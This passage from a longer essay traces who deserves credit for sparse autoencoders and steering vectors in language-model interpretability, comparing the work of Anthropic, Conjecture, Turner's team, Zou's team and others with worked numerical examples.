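Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs. This is hard to do by studying single neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so a researcher learns very little from knowing that it is active.

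One possible cause is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether the text is in Arabic script. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, called a direction. Some of these directions have to overlap, so features can interfere with one another. The network can tolerate this if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once.

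Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features. It can give them three directions, spaced evenly around a circle:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only B is active, with a strength of 2, the activation is 2 × B, or about (−1, 1.73). B and C both lower the first neuron's value, so that neuron alone can't show which of the two is present. A researcher who knew the three directions could identify the feature, but in a real network nobody knows them in advance.

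### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. The encoder turns an activation into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Write x for the activation, f for the list of strengths and x̂ for the reconstruction. In Anthropic's version,

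encoder: f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

decoder: x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

W_e and W_d are grids of adjustable numbers, b_e and b_d are adjustable constants called biases, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of W_d has length 1 and gives the direction of one feature. The columns form the dictionary, which usually has more directions than the layer has neurons.

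The first part of the loss, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second part, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a chosen number λ. Training adjusts the grids and biases to minimize the average loss over many activations.

Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three directions in the example, uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, and has biases of zero. For the activation (−1, 1.73), the encoder computes −1 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C. ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0. The decoder computes 2 × B, which is the original activation.

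The L1 penalty matters because other lists of strengths would rebuild the activation just as well. A, B and C cancel out when added in equal amounts, so strengths of 1, 3 and 1 also give (−1, 1.73). With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for that list and 0.2 for the sparse list, so training favours the sparse one, which identifies the right feature.

The method has weaknesses even here. If A and B are both active with a strength of 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and this encoder finds each at only half strength because they interfere. A large penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. With λ = 1, perfect reconstruction of the first activation gives a loss of 2, but giving B a strength of 1.5 reduces the loss to 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75.

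### From neuroscience to *Toy Models*

Sparse codes are much older than language models. In the 1990s, neuroscientists such as Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied how a brain could represent what it senses with only a few neurons active at a time. Finding a suitable set of directions from data became known as sparse coding or dictionary learning. The sparse autoencoder is one of the simplest of the many algorithms for doing this.

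Language researchers later applied these ideas to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language-processing program. Manaal Faruqui and colleagues did so in 2015 and Sanjeev Arora and colleagues in 2018, both with sparse coding, and a team led by Anant Subramanian used a sparse autoencoder. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. As Bricken and colleagues describe it, Yun's team looked for fewer features than the 12-layer model had dimensions, so it was not trying to undo superposition. (How far alignment researchers acknowledged this older work is a matter of citation.)

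Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition* in September 2022. The paper reported that very small networks develop superposition during training when the useful features are sparse. It also set out three strategies for dealing with superposition: build models without it, use dictionary learning to find the features in an ordinary model, or combine the two. Anthropic had therefore publicly proposed dictionary learning for this purpose a year before the twin papers, but had not yet shown that it worked.

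### Conjecture's interim report

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, made the first public attempt at this in December 2022, when they posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which they labelled an interim research report. They began with artificial data because it was the only data on which they could check whether the method had found the right features.

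They chose 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions and generated activations by mixing about five of them at a time. Some directions were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations alone. Then, for each true direction, they found the most similar one in the learned dictionary and averaged these similarities, a measure they named mean max cosine similarity. With a suitable penalty, the autoencoder recovered almost all the true directions, even when the dictionary was several times larger than necessary.

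This slightly surprised the team, because an autoencoder could have reconstructed the data well using the wrong directions. Other researchers they had talked to had also been unsure of the outcome. The finding meant that people could start with a very simple algorithm.

The results on a real language model were much weaker. On a six-layer model with 31 million parameters, the measurements looked so different from those on artificial data that the team couldn't tell whether it had found real features. Conjecture published anyway so that others could work on the problem in parallel.

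Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did more work in January and February 2023 and posted the slides at the end of April. They had switched to a tiny model with only 64 neurons in its MLP layer (a block of neurons inside each layer of a transformer). The measurements now resembled those on artificial data, and they suspected that they had trained the earlier autoencoders too briefly. They estimated very tentatively that about 600 features were easy to label, including one for the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". In *Minor sparse coding update*, they marked six of 31 randomly sampled features as mixed or possibly mixed.

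In early June, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith reproduced Conjecture's experiments on artificial data and released their code, because Conjecture's was proprietary. Two weeks later they reproduced the results on small transformers. By then, Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and another researcher, Adam Shai, had also replicated the artificial-data results. The paper Cunningham and Smith published with three others that September grew out of this work.

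### Anthropic's search in 2022 and 2023

After *Toy Models*, Anthropic's team tried all three strategies it had proposed. It spent a long time trying to build models without superposition, and even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

Bricken and colleagues explain this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. Its data contains four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so it produces a neuron with two unrelated meanings even though there is no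 superposition.

That persuaded Anthropic to give up on the first strategy. Conjecture was leaning the other way at the end of 2022. Its report included a very uncertain estimate that a model with 256 dimensions might have over 100,000 features, in which case extracting them from a large model could cost more than training the model had. Models without superposition therefore looked "increasingly attractive" to its authors. (Sharkey later regretted giving the number, because people read too much into it.)

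On 24 May 2023, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* announced that the team was concentrating on dictionary learning and building the infrastructure for a large-scale study. The team had not settled on an algorithm. The experiment in the update used a traditional dictionary-learning method on artificial data, but the team worried that such methods were so powerful that they might find features in the activations that the language model itself could not access. Autoencoders were a safer choice because they have about the same abilities as a layer of the model, but the team had found them fragile and sensitive to their settings.

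By October they had chosen the autoencoder, citing the same worry and an autoencoder's ability to learn from an enormous number of examples.

### The two papers side by side

The outside team published first, and Anthropic's paper followed on 4 October 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists affiliations with EleutherAI, a non-profit; MATS, a research training programme; the Bristol AI Safety Centre; and Apollo Research, which Sharkey had co-founded after leaving Conjecture. None of these is a lab or a university. The 2024 conference version lists Huben first, so the paper is also cited as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

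| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | Anthropic's own model with 1 layer |
| Source of activations | Mainly the residual stream | MLP layer |
| Numbers in each activation | 512 or 1,024 | 512 |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied | Untied |
| Biases | Encoder only | Encoder and decoder |
| Training examples | About 10 million | 8 billion |
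| Dead neurons | No treatment | Resampling |
| Automated scoring | OpenAI's models | Claude |

The Pythia models are openly available, so anyone could repeat the outside team's experiments. These models are also much larger than Anthropic's, which had roughly 13 million parameters by Huben's estimate, most of them for converting words to numbers and back. The residual stream is a running total that carries information between a transformer's layers. Each layer reads from it and adds to it, while the MLP layer computes something new from it.

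With tied weights, the encoder and decoder use the same directions, as in the worked example above. The outside team's equations are f = ReLU(Mx + b) and x̂ = Mᵀf, where Mᵀ is the grid M with its rows and columns swapped. Tying the weights halves the memory needed and leaves no doubt about which direction represents a feature. Anthropic let the encoder and decoder grids differ and found that this helped the autoencoder separate similar features. The choices suited the data, since Cunningham and colleagues saw no loss of performance from tied weights on the residual stream but some loss on MLP layers.

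A dead neuron is a unit in the autoencoder that never activates, so training can't improve it. Four times during training, Anthropic found the units that hadn't activated in the last 12,500 steps and reset them to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. The outside team also had dead neurons but didn't try to fix them.

An engineer could switch from one version to the other by changing a few lines of code. Both versions use a loss with the same two parts and learn the same kind of dictionary. By the practical test that separates SLiC-HF from DPO, they are one method with different settings. The largest difference is the amount of training, which differs by a factor of about 800.

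### What each paper showed

Cunningham's team had the better evidence that the method worked on ordinary language models and that it beat the alternatives. The team scored each feature by having an AI model describe it from passages where it was active, then use the description to predict how active it would be on other passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Sparse autoencoder features scored higher on average than neurons, random directions, and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA).

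The advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4 of the smaller Pythia model, ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the dictionary features did little better than any of the alternatives. Many individual features were also hard to explain. The first five in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

The outside team also used its features to edit a model's behaviour. Given the text "Alice and Bob went to the shop, and Alice gave a snack to", a language model should continue with "Bob". The team replaced some of the feature strengths with those from a sentence containing another name, and measured how far the model's predictions shifted towards the new name. Sparse features required fewer and smaller changes than PCA for the same shift. The team also traced a feature that predicts a closing bracket back to features in earlier layers, which is impossible in a model with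 one layer.

Anthropic studied a simpler model in far more depth. One of the model's features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the feature is active, and 98% where it is strongly active. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at its maximum made the model produce Arabic text after a list of numbers. No single neuron had the same function.

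To see whether such features were typical, one author rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not even guess what it represented, while the median feature scored 12. This is impressive, but it is weak evidence for a general claim because the only human rater worked on the project and the sample held only 162 features and neurons. Claude's automated ratings also favoured the features.

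Anthropic's scale also let Bricken and colleagues observe what they called feature splitting, in which one feature becomes several in a larger dictionary. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, one of which responded to base64 that contained ordinary text. This suggests that there may be no single correct number of features. They also trained a second language model from a different random start and found that the typical feature had a close match there, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

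Anthropic's team also measured how much of the model the features explained. When they replaced the MLP layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the layer's benefit. A much larger dictionary raised this to 94.5%. The team warned against reading too much into these percentages, because explaining the remainder could require very many rare features.

Each paper made the other more convincing. Anthropic studied a one-layer model, which is an unusual case because its features act almost directly on the output. It cited the outside team's results on larger models as a reason to think its own would generalise. The outside team had trained on relatively little data, and Anthropic showed that more data made the features clearer.

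### Who had read whom

Much of the contact between the two sides went through Trenton Bricken. Sharkey and his co-authors thanked him for comments on their December 2022 report. He later replicated its main experiment, and the October 2023 paper's contribution statement credits him with first implementing sparse autoencoders in Anthropic's project and arguing for them. The statement gives no dates, so it is unclear whether he was arguing for them before he read Conjecture's draft.

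Bricken could have arrived at sparse feature dictionaries without Conjecture, because he had been studying sparse networks as an academic. His Harvard doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), includes *Towards Monosemanticity* as its fourth chapter. The first three are about human memory, learning without forgetting, and how noise during training makes networks sparse. Conjecture cited the research on noise in its report and tested whether adding noise could replace or assist the L1 penalty, but found no benefit.

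A comment under Conjecture's report also gives direct evidence that Anthropic was already working on the idea. Tristan Hume, who led an early version of Anthropic's project, wrote that the company had recently been doing very similar work, training autoencoders to find sparse codes, using artificial data and small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Anthropic had not yet published any results from the project, and Sharkey replied that he looked forward to seeing them.

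Hume's comment also shows that Anthropic learned something from the report. His team had not tried Conjecture's three ways of choosing the dictionary size, and he preferred Conjecture's similarity measure to Anthropic's in one respect, because it ran on an understandable scale from 0 to 1. By May 2023 Anthropic was using that measure. In its update that month, Anthropic cited Conjecture's work and thanked Sharkey and colleagues for helpful comments.

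The two teams stayed in contact until publication. Cunningham, Ewart, Huben and Smith, four of the outside paper's five authors, gave feedback on Anthropic's paper. Huben believed each team had been pleasantly surprised to learn what the other was doing. Three days after Anthropic's paper came out, he wrote that both teams had followed Conjecture's lead, but that he did not know how directly Conjecture's report had inspired Anthropic.

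Anthropic's authors wrote that the outside researchers had "independently investigated the sparse autoencoder approach in response to Toy Models". They also wrote that Sharkey and colleagues "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", which Anthropic had been exploring as one option among several. This is generous by the standards of priority disputes. (The same passage gets a detail wrong: it gives Conjecture's language model one layer instead of six.)

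### Removing one work at a time

Hill and Stein could judge independence from the dates in a protein database. Alignment researchers have no such database, and dates alone would not show whether a conversation or an earlier interim report had influenced the work.

Treating independence as a matter of degree is more useful. A paper depends on an earlier work to the extent that, without that work, it would have appeared much later, in a very different form, or not at all.

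Neither the outside paper nor Anthropic's 2023 paper is independent of *Toy Models*. The outside paper built on Conjecture's report, which Conjecture presented as a response to Anthropic's findings on superposition, and Anthropic's paper continued the company's own earlier work. Without *Toy Models*, the whole sequence would probably have been different. Somebody would probably still have tried sparse autoencoders on language models, given the earlier work on word embeddings and Yun's team's work on a transformer, but there is no reason to expect that two such similar papers would have appeared in the same autumn.

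The outside paper continued Conjecture's research with a mostly new team, and it almost certainly would not exist without Conjecture's report. Cunningham and Smith started by replicating the report, and Sharkey supervised the project and is one of its authors. The slides from April 2023 listed next steps that included larger language models, comparisons with neurons and random directions, automated labelling, and editing a model through its features. The September paper did all of these.

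Anthropic would probably have published its paper even without the work of Sharkey and colleagues. The company had itself proposed dictionary learning, it was working on autoencoders according to Hume's comment, and Bricken had his own reasons to be interested in sparsity. But the paper might have taken longer or used another algorithm. As late as May 2023 the team was undecided about the algorithm, and it described the autoencoder as the kind of set-up that Sharkey and colleagues had explored.

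In a later comment on Conjecture's report, Sharkey estimated that the report had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. If the upper figure applied in full to Anthropic's paper, the paper would have come out in February 2024 without the report, instead of October 2023. Sharkey had good reason to be proud of the report, so his modest estimate is fairly believable, although he could not know what Anthropic would otherwise have done.

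Without the paper from Cunningham's team, Anthropic's would have appeared at about the same time and with nearly the same content. Anthropic's team had announced the project in May, and they trained 90 dictionaries, some of them very large, which they could not have done in the few weeks after the other paper came out. They would have lost some useful feedback and their best evidence from larger models. Cunningham's paper would even more clearly have appeared without Anthropic's, since it was published first and the plans for it go back to Conjecture's slides.

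The two 2023 papers were largely independent of each other, but they did not independently discover the sparse autoencoder as a tool for superposition, since one came directly from Conjecture's report and the other from a project that had used it. Anthropic was the first to propose dictionary learning as an answer to superposition. Conjecture has the better claim to the first public demonstration that a simple sparse autoencoder could work for this purpose, at least on artificial data. Both later teams share credit for the first convincing results on language models, with the outside team a few weeks ahead.

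Anthropic also has stronger evidence of independence than most teams that publish second, because its May update publicly described the project four months before the outside paper came out.

The test is limited because nobody can observe how 2023 would have gone otherwise, and most of the evidence comes from people who wanted either to claim credit or to be gracious about it. The answer also depends on how closely the imagined paper has to resemble the real one. Anthropic would almost certainly have published something on dictionary learning, but a paper built on a different algorithm might not have looked like the same invention as the outside team's.

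Removing one work at a time can also hide an influence. Suppose either Conjecture's report or Bricken's academic research would have been enough to bring Anthropic to sparse autoencoders. Removing only one would then change nothing, so neither would appear to have mattered, even though at least one did. This may have happened here, which is why Conjecture's effect on Anthropic's paper remains the least certain part of this history.

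Readers can quickly lose track of the order. A reviewer of Conjecture's report, writing on the forum where it appeared, initially described the outside work as a reproduction of Anthropic's results. Sharkey pointed out that the dates ruled this out, and the reviewer apologised and corrected the review. Sharkey also took the two 2023 papers as partial support for Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, rough results, which some had criticised. If his team had waited for a polished paper, Cunningham and Smith would have had nothing to replicate that June.

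### What later research found

Labs soon invested heavily in the method. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, after worries that it would not work at that size. Cunningham, by then at Anthropic, was a co-author. OpenAI also scaled up the method, but *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) replaced the L1 penalty with a direct limit on how many features can be active at once, an idea that dates from 2013. The L1 penalty, which both 2023 papers used, was therefore not essential to the method.

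It is less clear that a network really uses these features. In his comment on Conjecture's report, Sharkey wrote that the features are probably too fine-grained, that the L1 penalty makes their strengths too low, and that a dictionary doesn't explain how features interact. In March 2024, researchers studying a model trained on the board game Othello reported that sparse autoencoders had found only 9 of 180 features describing the state of the board. A year later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the method lower priority after simpler techniques did better at detecting harmful requests.

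Sharkey moved on from splitting up a network's activations to splitting up its parameters. When he discussed that research in AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the host still introduced him as best known for his early work on sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are a widely used research tool, but priority for them would matter more if they had turned out to reveal the basic units of a neural network, as many people hoped in 2023.

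## Does naming or popularising a method make it yours: steering vectors

Once researchers have found a direction that represents a concept in a network, they can use it to change what the model does. Anthropic's team did this when it held one sparse autoencoder feature at its maximum and the model began to write Arabic. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour without retraining. This takes less work than Anthropic's method because nobody has to train a sparse autoencoder first.

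At least six teams published ways of making steering vectors between May 2022 and December 2023. One team named them, another found the quickest way to make them, and a third gave the wider research area its best-known name. The question of who invented steering can therefore have several correct answers.

### How to make a steering vector

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, give the simplest recipe:

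1. Choose two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate".
2. Run the model on each prompt and record its activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first.
4. Multiply the difference by a number c, which sets the strength of the effect.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the result to the activations at the same layer, and let the model continue.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the prompt is "I hate you because". The later layers use the first number as the score for a kind ending and the second as the score for a cruel one. As in the Bradley-Terry model, an ending that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen.

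The prompt "Love" produces the activation (3, 1) and "Hate" produces (1, 2). Subtracting the second from the first gives the steering vector (2, −1). The user's prompt produces (1, 3). Without steering, the kind ending scores two points lower than the other ending and has a 12% chance.

| c | Activation after steering | Chance of a kind ending |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 4) | 0.7% |
| 0 | (1, 3) | 12% |
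| 1 | (3, 2) | 73% |
| 2 | (5, 1) | 98% |

Adding "Love" alone would raise both scores, giving (4, 4) and a 50% chance. The subtraction is meant to remove whatever the two prompts have in common.

Turner's team used GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1,600 numbers in each activation. They typically set the coefficient c between 3 and 15. Without steering, the model finished "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the love vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

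The need for the subtraction is less certain. Turner and colleagues found that adding one prompt's activations was less effective than adding the difference between two prompts' activations. But in a blind comparison of two versions of the love vector, a reader preferred "Love" alone 15 times and "Love" minus "Hate" 12 times, which is no real difference.

### Vector arithmetic before 2023

The vector arithmetic behind steering vectors is much older than the method itself. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and two colleagues at Microsoft showed that word embeddings capture some analogies. For example, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". By 2016 researchers had done something similar with networks that generate images, finding a direction they could move along to make a generated face smile.

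Work on steering language models came later. In 2020, the Plug and Play Language Model used a separate classifier to push a language model's activations towards a chosen topic or tone as it generated text. The method needed a new classifier for each property and recomputed the push for each text, so it did not produce a reusable vector.

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) tested whether a single vector could make an unmodified language model write one particular sentence. They added a random vector to the activations of the smallest GPT-2 model and measured how likely the model was to write the sentence. They then used gradient descent to adjust the vector in small steps until the model wrote it.

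They tried this on sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia. When they added the vector in the middle of the network, the model reproduced the sentences almost perfectly, scoring above 99 on BLEU, which measures overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. This worked even if they added the vector only at the first word. It failed at the two ends of the network, scoring 34 at the word embeddings and 7 just before the output.

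A vector that makes a model recite one sentence is not what people now mean by steering. But the same paper goes on to something much closer. Subramani and colleagues took 100 positive and 100 negative reviews from the website Yelp and found a vector for each. They averaged the vectors in each group, subtracted one average from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the vector for a new sentence:

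new vector = old vector + λ × (average for target style − average for source style)

With λ = 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". Going from positive to negative was harder. At 1.5, a sentence praising a taste turned into repetitive text about bitterness, and the word "unpleasant" appeared only at 2. Overall, the method did about as well as several models designed to change a text's style, but much worse than methods borrowed from machine translation.

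The 2022 paper already used the method of subtracting one vector from another, scaling the difference and adding it to a third. Its weakness was the amount of computation needed to get the vectors, since every review and every sentence to be changed required its own search by gradient descent.

### From mazes to chat models

Turner's team reached the idea differently, while studying a small maze-solving network in early 2023. They found that adding a vector to the network's activations made it go to the top-right corner of the maze. In May, Turner and four colleagues described the same technique for GPT-2-XL in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. They wrote that others had already steered language models by adding activation vectors, but that they were the first to do so without using optimization to find the vectors.

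The preprint followed in August. In its clearest test, the team asked the model to continue "I went up to my friend and said" 200 times, after adding a vector made from the word "weddings" and an empty prompt. At the best layer, over 90% of the continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector made almost no difference to the model's answers on 29,774 general-knowledge sentences. *ActAdd*, the announcement of the preprint, said the new experiments made the team more confident that steering left the model's other abilities intact.

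Counting wedding words is a crude measure, and the method did not always work. The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make the model speak French and didn't find one. A reader then partly succeeded by adding 56 vectors to a smaller GPT-2, which produced text that looked like French but made little sense.

In June, between the forum post and the preprint, Kenneth Li and four colleagues at Harvard University published inference-time intervention, a method for making models more truthful. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, for each attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between words). Each probe used the head's activations to predict whether a statement was labelled true or false. For every new word the model generated, they shifted the activations of the heads with the most accurate probes in the direction of true statements.

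Turner's team was a month ahead of Li if its forum post counts as publication, and two months behind if only preprints count. Turner and colleagues describe Li's method as similar to theirs and independently developed, which is easy to believe because a month is very little time to design, run and write up such a project after reading the post. Li's method needed dozens or hundreds of labelled examples, while Turner's could work with two prompts.

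The most ambitious paper, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), came out in October and presented an approach to reading and controlling a model's internal representations. In its basic method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), researchers give a model many short texts and ask how much of some concept, such as honesty, each contains. They then use principal component analysis to find the direction along which the activations vary most. They can use the same direction to detect the concept or to steer the model.

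The 21 authors applied this to honesty, morality, emotion, power-seeking and several other topics. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by 18.1 percentage points. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model completed famous quotations word for word 89% of the time. Subtracting a direction for memorised text reduced this to 48% or 38%, depending on which texts the direction came from. Adding a shuffled version of the vector left the rate at 85% or more, so the drop did not come just from disturbing the model. After the subtraction, the model could still date historical events almost as accurately as before.

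*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a preprint released in December with Turner as last-named author, applied the method to a chat model. Instead of one pair of prompts, the team used many pairs of good and bad examples of a behaviour, such as factual and made-up answers, and averaged the differences so that the quirks of any one pair would matter less. They added the average at every position after the user's prompt. If a second pair in the worked example gave a difference of (2, −3), the average would be (2, −2).

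Another December preprint, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023), also computes its vector from averages. The vector is the average activation over texts with the desired property, minus the average over a sample of ordinary training text. The two December methods differ mainly in what they subtract.

Both methods are also very close to Subramani's arithmetic from 2022. Because the average of many differences equals the difference between two averages, the vector that Rimsky and colleagues use is the average activation for the good examples minus the average for the bad ones. Subramani's formula is the same, but it uses vectors found by gradient descent instead of activations from ordinary runs of the model.

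| First public | Team | Where the authors worked | Source of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Subramani and colleagues | Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit; Arrive Bio, a company | Gradient descent for each sentence |
| May 2023 | Turner and colleagues | MATS; University of Bristol; Arb Research; some independent | One pair of prompts |
| June 2023 | Li and colleagues | Harvard University | Labelled true and false statements |
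| October 2023 | Zou and colleagues | Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; EleutherAI; seven universities | Main direction of variation over many texts |
| December 2023 | Rimsky and colleagues | Anthropic, among others | Average over many pairs of examples |

### Four kinds of credit

People arguing about who invented steering often conflate four contributions: the first instance, the simplest recipe, the name, and the demonstration that led others to use it.

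Subramani's team has the best claim to the first steering vectors, at least for language models and for vectors that stay fixed once found. Turner and colleagues accept this. In their preprint, they credit Subramani's team and a 2023 project by Hernandez, Li and Andreas with having "pioneered" what they call activation engineering. Someone who counts any change to a language model's activations could go back to the Plug and Play Language Model, and someone who counts any neural network could go back to the work on smiling faces. These broader definitions push the date back by including methods that someone who wants to steer a chatbot could not use without changes.

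Turner's team can claim only the simplest recipe for steering vectors. Subramani's team had already subtracted, scaled and added vectors. Their abstract mentions this arithmetic and a full section tests it, so by Don Patinkin's standard they intended it as part of their contribution. Turner's team discovered that the activations from two ordinary runs of the model are good enough, so nobody needs to search for a vector. This replaced a slow procedure with one that took minutes to try, and readers of the forum post tried it.

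It was not obvious that the recipe would work, even though it is so simple that it may not seem to deserve credit. GPT-2's training had never involved adding together activations from two or three texts, and there was no particular reason to expect sensible English from the result. Turner and colleagues list the fact that it works as their first contribution.

Subramani and colleagues introduced the name "steering vectors" in 2022, and it has lasted better than most of its rivals. Turner's team first called its method "algebraic value editing", but dropped that name because it implied that they knew what a model's values were. They settled on "activation addition" for the method and "activation engineering" for the field. A later version of their preprint uses the field's name in its title, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*.

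"Representation engineering", the name Zou and colleagues chose, covers more than steering. *An Introduction to Representation Engineering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described the approach as intervening on activations while the model runs. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and is the last author of Zou's paper, objected there under the name Dan H. He said that many of the best methods change the weights, the model's adjustable numbers, and that "representation" was meant to include both weights and activations.

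A broad name for a method makes it easy to claim credit for later work. In 2024, Hendrycks commented on a forum post about editing a model's weights so that the model could no longer use a certain direction. He wrote that his team had already edited weights in an earlier paper. A reader checked the paper and could not find that kind of edit. The paper does contain a method that changes weights through further training, but the new method needed no training.

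Naming a field also doesn't guarantee credit for the method. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) uses Zou's name for the field in its title but credits the initial work on activation steering to Turner's and Li's teams. Other researchers trace activation steering to Subramani's paper. Using the label without treating the people who coined it as the inventors seems right, because a name helps readers find related work but isn't evidence of who did what first.

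Credit for the demonstration that led others to use the method is the hardest to assign. Turner's forum post had an early effect on alignment researchers. While it was still only a forum post, it was discussed by a reading group at Google DeepMind, whose members wondered why it was not on arXiv. One commenter called it the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen, but soon decided that RLHF was more impressive.

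Zou's paper showed that the approach could apply to many safety problems, and Rimsky's showed how to use it on a modern chat model. A reduction in made-up answers might persuade a company to change how it controls a chatbot, while a vector that makes GPT-2 talk about weddings would not.

Turner's team probably did the most to interest alignment researchers in steering, while Zou's paper reached more of the wider field. But none of this evidence measures influence directly, and someone who started using steering in 2024 could easily have read all three.

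### Belinkov's complaint

Yonatan Belinkov, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, had studied the internal representations of language models for years before Zou's paper came out. In 2023 he welcomed it on social media as important work, but complained that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" on the subject from the previous five years or so. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) quotes the post and reports that his complaint covered direct precedents and better baselines (existing methods that researchers compare a new one against). It presents the post as one of several complaints from language researchers that newcomers to interpretability were reinventing older methods.

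The October 2023 version of Zou's paper cites this research, including Belinkov's own 2022 review of linear probes, and calls probes a common tool. It also cites a 2021 study that removed directions found by probes and measured how much worse the model became at certain tasks, as well as Li's method, Turner's preprint and four of the forum posts that led up to the preprint. Belinkov's complaint would seem unfair to anyone who judged the paper by the length of its reference list.

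But Belinkov had a point, because the paper cites earlier work without fully engaging with it. According to the introduction, the view from neuroscience that thought depends on patterns across many neurons "currently has no analogue in machine learning". That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own discussion of word embeddings and probes, since research on both had studied such patterns for a decade. The reference list also omits Subramani's paper, the most direct precedent for steering a language model with a vector, although Turner and colleagues had discussed it two months earlier in a preprint that Zou's team cites.

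In *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded to a popular blog post that he thought gave the paper by Zou's team too much credit. He argued that the natural baseline was a linear probe, and that in the one experiment where Zou's team used that baseline, the probe was just as good at detecting a concept. The probe was much worse at controlling the model. Greenblatt still thought the paper made useful contributions, including a clear framework, a single method for both detection and control, and more evidence that the method could work without labels.

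That experiment compared five ways of finding a direction, including logistic regression (a standard kind of linear probe) and subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", as Turner's team had done in May. The paper therefore tested its closest rivals, but presented them as options within its own framework. Andy Zou has likewise agreed that probes are one technique within representation engineering. He added that LAT often needs no labels, and that ordinary probes often generalise poorly and fail to control the model.

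This answers the technical objection fairly well but does little to address the complaint about credit. Linear probes were in use by 2017, six years before anyone called them part of representation engineering. Researchers who had worked on them all that time could reasonably object to seeing their method listed as a branch of somebody else's new field.

Hendrycks had made a similar complaint in May 2023, five months before Belinkov's complaint about a paper Hendrycks co-authored. When Turner's forum post appeared, Hendrycks pressed the team over its treatment of related work, particularly task vectors, which are differences between a model's weights before and after extra training. Another commenter found it worrying that nobody else on the forum had raised the point. Turner replied that task vectors require retraining and activation vectors don't, and the team expanded the post's section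 on earlier work.

These exchanges were about how much credit a team owes to earlier work that it did not use but could have found. Nobody accused anyone of copying. Turner's team handled this better than Zou's. Its post said plainly which part was new, and the preprint has a table that sorts earlier methods by how they find a vector and whether they change weights or activations. The table shows that Turner's team claims one cell of it. It is harder to be so exact in a paper that announces a new field, because the team has to persuade readers that many separate results belong together.

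### The labs came later

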